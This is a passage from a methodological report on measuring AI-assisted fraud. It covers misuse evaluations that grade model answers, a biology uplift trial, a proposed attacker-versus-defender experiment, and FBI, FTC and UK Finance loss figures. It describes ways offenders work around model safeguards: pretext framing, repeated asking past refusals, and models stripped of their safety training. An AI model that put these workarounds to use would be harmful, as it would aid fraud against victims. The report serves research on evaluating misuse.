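The evidence for many safeguards is thin, partly because studies of AI misuse often measure only what an offender gets from a model. They count harmful answers or completed tasks, but not whether the target would refuse, the bank would stop the payment or the police would trace it. A model's score can therefore change a lot without any change in how well defenders can resist or detect the offence.

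### Scoring a model's answers

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested how much help 14 language models gave with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each test used 12 fixed prompts in sequence, two for each of six stages of an offence, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims. In one version the user openly stated a criminal purpose, and in another the user asked for the same information under a pretext, such as preparing a security talk.

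A language model graded all 20,088 answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. The actionability scale measured whether an offender could use the answer as it stood. A refusal scored 1, generic information scored 2, and material ready for immediate use scored 4. The information scale compared the answer with what an ordinary web search would find. Most answers scored 1 or 2, with 88.5% doing so on actionability and 67.5% on information. Only 5.6% of all answers scored 4 or more on actionability, compared with 22.5% of answers from models retrained to remove their safety training.

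Mai and colleagues conclude that the models offered little help to a user who made no serious effort to get around their safeguards. The evidence supports this well for written advice from 2025 models. The comparison with web search is weaker, because nobody attempted the tasks with a search engine and the graders relied on experts' intuition about what a search would find. The team suggests that future work include a real search baseline and comparisons with human performance.

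This evaluation covers the defender's side only through its prompts about evading detection. The grader scored the advice, but nobody tested it against a bank's software, so an answer could earn a high score for a trick that every bank already catches.

### Why low scores can coexist with many victims

About 10% of the Braunschweig employees clicked on personalised AI emails, and an AI persuaded almost half the volunteers in the romance-scam experiment to install an app. These results don't contradict the 88.5% figure, which is a share of answers, not victims.

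An offender can ignore a model's refusals and use the answers it gives. Suppose a model refuses nine requests in ten. An offender who keeps asking will need ten requests on average to get a usable email, which might take a few minutes. If he sends it to 1,000 people and 10% comply, he has 100 victims, as many as if the model had helped at once. He can also choose a model without safety training. At the rate for those models, a sequence of 12 prompts produces almost three ready-to-use answers on average.

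Many persuasive messages look harmless. A conference invitation or a friendly question about someone's day contains no information about how to commit a crime, so it adds little to what an offender could find through a web search, even if one recipient in ten falls for it. In the romance-scam experiment, the AI held the conversation itself, whereas Mai and colleagues tested models mainly as advisers.

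A high score can mislead too. A model might score well for producing a flawless fake invoice, but the fraud would still fail if the company called its supplier before paying. The scores help track how much effort a model could save an offender and how well its safeguards work, but they give very little evidence of whether anyone would resist or detect the offence.

### A careful trial with no defender in it

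An evaluation can also measure what people achieve with a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

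Studies of fraud could copy several features of this trial. The control group had search engines, videos and online forums, so the trial compared AI with a realistic alternative. The researchers registered their main outcome before the work began. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the people who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The team also recorded partial progress, which showed an advantage that pass rates alone would have hidden. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

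The trial also shows how a well-designed study can end up too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result therefore doesn't rule out a real benefit from AI. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

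Nobody in the trial tried to stop the participants. The researchers supplied the materials and an equipped laboratory, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Outside the trial, a supplier might question an order or an AI company might notice the requests. Leaving out such defenders makes sense in a study of whether novices can learn laboratory skills, but the result covers only the attacker's side. Fraud researchers can add a defender more easily, because every fraud has a target and usually involves a bank.

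### Giving AI to neither side, one side or both

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* recommends that analysts consider existing defences and how they could adapt. An experiment with four groups could turn that advice into a measurement. This design is a suggestion, not an established protocol, and its figures are invented.

Researchers could hire testers to prepare fraudulent payment requests, half of them with AI. Bank staff would check these requests mixed in with honest ones, and half the staff would have an AI assistant. The researchers would assign requests to staff at random and hold all staff to the same false alarm rate.

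| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 80% detected, 20% missed | 90% detected, 10% missed |
| Attacker with AI | 60% detected, 40% missed | 78% detected, 22% missed |

A study that gave AI only to the attacker would find that the share of offences that go undetected doubled, from 20% to 40%. That result applies to a bank whose attackers adopted AI before it did. If both sides have AI, the share rises only from 20% to 22%, which is still a defender asymmetry, but a slight one.

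In the column for defenders with AI, the missed share more than doubles, from 10% to 22%, when the attacker also adopts AI. The bank's AI reduces the damage, but it doesn't reduce the proportional advantage the attacker gains from AI.

The attacker's AI raises the missed share by 20 percentage points when the bank has no AI and by 12 points when it has AI. Researchers could conclude that defensive AI reduces the effect of offensive AI if they report only these increases, or that it does not if they report only the ratios, so they should publish all four rates.

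These studies also need to control the number of attempts. If every attacker makes 1,000 attempts, differences in the share of offences missed reflect the defender's position. If every attacker has one working week, AI may also increase the number of attempts. With 2,000 attempts and AI on both sides, the bank would miss 440 offences, compared with 200 when neither side had AI and the attacker made 1,000 attempts, but most of that increase comes from the extra attempts. Running the experiment once with fixed attempts and once with fixed time would separate the two effects, and the fixed-time version could show whether staff fall behind when there are more attempts.

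### Outcomes to record

A detection rate covers only part of the defender's position. An experiment could record six outcomes:

| Outcome | What to record | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Share of targets who do what the offender asks | Counting a suspicious target who still pays as safe |
| Detection rate | Share of offences flagged when the defender flags a fixed share of honest cases, such as 1% | Mistaking greater suspicion for greater skill |
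| Time to detection | Share flagged before the money leaves, within a day and within a month | Ignoring offences that nobody finds |
| Tracing | Share in which investigators identify who was behind the attempt | Treating a blocked payment as a solved case |
| Money recovered | Sums taken back from the offender, separately from refunds | Counting a bank's refund as the offender's loss |
| Reviewer hours | Staff time per offence caught, including time spent on false alarms | Treating extra checks as free |

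Some researchers already use parts of this list. Townsend's article on phishing tests supports counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team, and Squire recorded what happened to the simulated buyer's money.

Researchers can easily set software's false alarm rate by adjusting its threshold until it flags 1% of honest cases. Human reviewers have no threshold to adjust, but they can rate how suspicious each case seems, and researchers can later choose the cut-off that gives the same false alarm rate in every group. Measuring such a low rate precisely takes many honest cases. If staff flag 10 of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

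Average time to detection leaves out offences that nobody finds, just as median dwell time leaves out undiscovered computer intrusions. Plotting the share of offences found by each date avoids this. Hong and colleagues used the same kind of curve to show how many participants had completed each task as the weeks passed.

Tracing is the hardest outcome to simulate, because real investigators rely on legal powers and on cooperation from foreign banks. Researchers could plant a trail of invented accounts, telephone numbers and login records, then ask investigators who don't know the answer to follow it. This would test whether AI helps an offender leave fewer clues, but not whether a foreign bank would respond to a request for information.

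### How many people an experiment needs

Small experiments can miss large effects. A standard approximation for comparing two proportions is:

> people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the compliance rates that the researchers expect. The number 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell 4% compliance from 10%:

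> 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 280

The researchers need about 560 people, with 280 in each group. The romance-scam experiment had 22 participants, but it needed fewer because each of them talked to both partners and the difference was larger.

With the invented detection rates, an experiment would need about 80 offences per group to distinguish 80% detection from 60%, but about 6,500 to distinguish 80% from 78%. An experiment with 200 per group would almost certainly detect the harm from giving AI only to the attacker, but would probably find no significant difference between giving AI to both sides and giving it to neither. That result would not prove that the sides were evenly matched, because the experiment would be far too small to detect a gap of two percentage points.

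Rare outcomes make a difference harder to detect, as in the biology trial. If compliance is 1% and 2.5% instead of 4% and 10%, the ratio is unchanged, but the researchers need about 1,200 people per group. With the planned 280 per group, their chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 27%. A pilot study to estimate the control group's rate is therefore well worth running.

The formula also assumes that people respond independently, but colleagues warn each other. With 20 people in each office and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their responses, the required sample almost doubles, to about 546 people per group. Sending everyone in an office the same kind of message would at least stop a warning in one group from protecting people in the other.

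### Deceiving people and testing defenders who expect it

Targets who have agreed to a specific test know it is coming and may not behave normally, but those who have not agreed may feel humiliated or act on a false emergency. One compromise is to ask for consent months in advance, without revealing the date or type of the test. Any request made during the test should be harmless, and researchers should explain the test immediately afterwards. Employers should receive only group results, so that nobody loses a job over a failed test.

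Even with such consent, a call in the cloned voice of a sobbing child could cause real distress before anyone explains it. For scams like this, researchers can have actors or AI models play the victims and accept weaker evidence. They also have to decide what to publish. Mai and colleagues keep their prompts private and offer them to verified researchers on request. Researchers who study detection have even more reason to withhold details, because a list of tricks that got past a bank would help offenders.

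Bank staff who know about a test will look harder for fraud, especially if half the cases they review are fraudulent. A realistic base rate makes the experiment much larger. If 1% of cases are fraudulent, a test with 280 frauds needs 28,000 cases, which would take 14 reviewers 20 working days if each checked 100 cases a day. Researchers could save most of this work by hiding test cases among the bank's real ones, provided someone withdraws them before they affect a customer. They could also tell half the reviewers about the test and measure how much that changes their results.

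### Defences that adapt, and the choice of baseline

A single test can overstate lasting harm because defenders learn. In the simulated share market, a retrained detector caught every disguise that had fooled its predecessor. However, testing only after retraining can miss the harm done before it.

Suppose a bank faces 100 frauds a week, and its detection rate falls from 80% to 60% when offenders adopt AI. After six weeks the bank updates its software and detects 78%. By then it has missed 120 more frauds than it would have at its old rate. If the update had taken 26 weeks, the figure would have been 520. A test at the end of the year would give the bank the same score in either case.

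Experiments should measure detection before and after the defender's update, and report how long the update took and how many confirmed frauds the defender needed to learn from. Attackers should then get a turn to adapt. Repeating this for several rounds would show whether the defender keeps catching up or falls further behind.

The measured effect of AI can depend on what it is compared with. In the Braunschweig study, the AI's personalised emails were more effective than generic ones but less effective than a human expert's. A study could therefore compare AI with both a cheap alternative and the best one that an ordinary offender can afford. The control group in the biology trial had only the internet, which is a suitable baseline for a novice working without help, but a fraud gang may have experienced writers on low wages.

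"Without AI" is also hard to define for the defender, because banks and email providers have used machine learning for years. A study that switched all of it off would test a defender that no longer exists. A better comparison is between a bank's existing defences and the same defences plus a particular new tool. Researchers should also keep a fixed set of older attacks, since offenders who work without AI may soon be hard to find.

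### What American loss figures can show

Experiments can isolate causes but can't measure how much fraud takes place. People usually use national loss figures for that, but these rarely separate AI's effect from everything else. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is an exception because it labels complaints that mention AI. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) carried the AI label, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

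The label reflects what people report, so it can miss cases that involved AI and include cases that didn't. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Other victims may mistake a human caller for AI, as many listeners did in the survey of 4,100 adults.

The average complaint with the AI label involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the overall average. This looks like evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging, but the types of fraud explain part of the gap:

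| Type of crime | Average loss, AI-labelled complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fake technical support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| All types | $40,000 | $21,000 |

Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it is far more common among the AI-labelled complaints. Within a type of crime, losses in AI-labelled complaints are sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The large difference for business email compromise, in which offenders typically pose as executives or suppliers, is based on only 135 AI-labelled complaints, so a few very large losses could explain it.

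The FBI also publishes a figure that comes closer to measuring the defender's position. In 2025 its recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58%. These are a tiny share of all cases and probably favourable ones, because freezing works best when victims report quickly. The published total doesn't separate cases with the AI label. Comparing the success rate in those cases with the rate in similar cases without the label would give the FBI some evidence on whether AI makes money harder to recover.

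Complaints also miss people who haven't yet noticed the fraud. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. An AI that kept victims fooled for longer could temporarily reduce complaints.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC says reported losses rose by about 25% to a record of almost $16 billion. Adding this figure to the FBI's total could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

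Most victims never report a fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives the FTC's estimate that actual losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, roughly 15 times the reported sum. With so much unreported, if victims reported 10% of losses instead of 8%, the reported total would rise by 25% without any increase in fraud.

Scaling up the figures does not solve this. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled fraud truly cost $6.3 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million. The organisation's overall estimate is also about seven times the FBI's total. The $6.3 billion figure therefore seems to be based on the assumption that victims of AI-enabled fraud report it as often as other victims do, and any mistakes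 in labelling fraud as AI-enabled carry over into it.

### What British loss figures can show

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking association, has no AI category among its eight types of authorised fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves. It recorded £1.28 billion in losses for 2025, including £576 million from authorised fraud. Losses to offenders posing as chief executives fell to £5.6 million and losses to those posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million, while losses to investment and romance scams reached record levels.

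The fall in impersonation losses does not, on its own, rule out the possibility that cloned voices greatly weakened people's resistance. Banks were improving their defences at the same time, and UK Finance credits prevention and customer education for the fall. AI could have made impersonation more convincing while better payment checks more than made up for it.

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, losses from authorised fraud rose by 22% to £316 million and cases rose by 25% to 138,345. The average loss therefore fell slightly, and the increase in total losses came from a larger number of successful frauds. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money, so the figures don't show whether offenders tried more often or more of their targets complied. Some of the cases are also old, because victims can take years to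 recognise an investment or romance scam.

Differences in the periods compared and the payments counted may explain why UK Finance's figures seem to conflict with the evaluation of Britain's reimbursement rule, which found a 21% fall in scam losses. The evaluation compared the rule's first year with 2023, and UK Finance also counts international payments and frauds against larger companies, neither of which the rule covers.

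UK Finance publishes one figure that resembles a detection rate. In 2025, banks stopped 70p of every £1 that offenders tried to take through unauthorised fraud, such as using stolen card details. The figures in Business Quarter imply the same share for the first half of 2026, which suggests that these defences held steady. But the figure doesn't cover payments that offenders persuade victims to make, and it comes without a false alarm rate.

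Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify which AI model an offender used or how existing defences performed. A close study of randomly chosen cases could fill part of this gap. With 1,000 cases in which enough evidence survived, investigators could estimate the share involving AI to within about three percentage points. They could also record who first became suspicious, how long that took and how much money was recovered, then compare AI cases with others of the same type. The study would still miss unreported frauds, which matter most if AI is good at hiding fraud.
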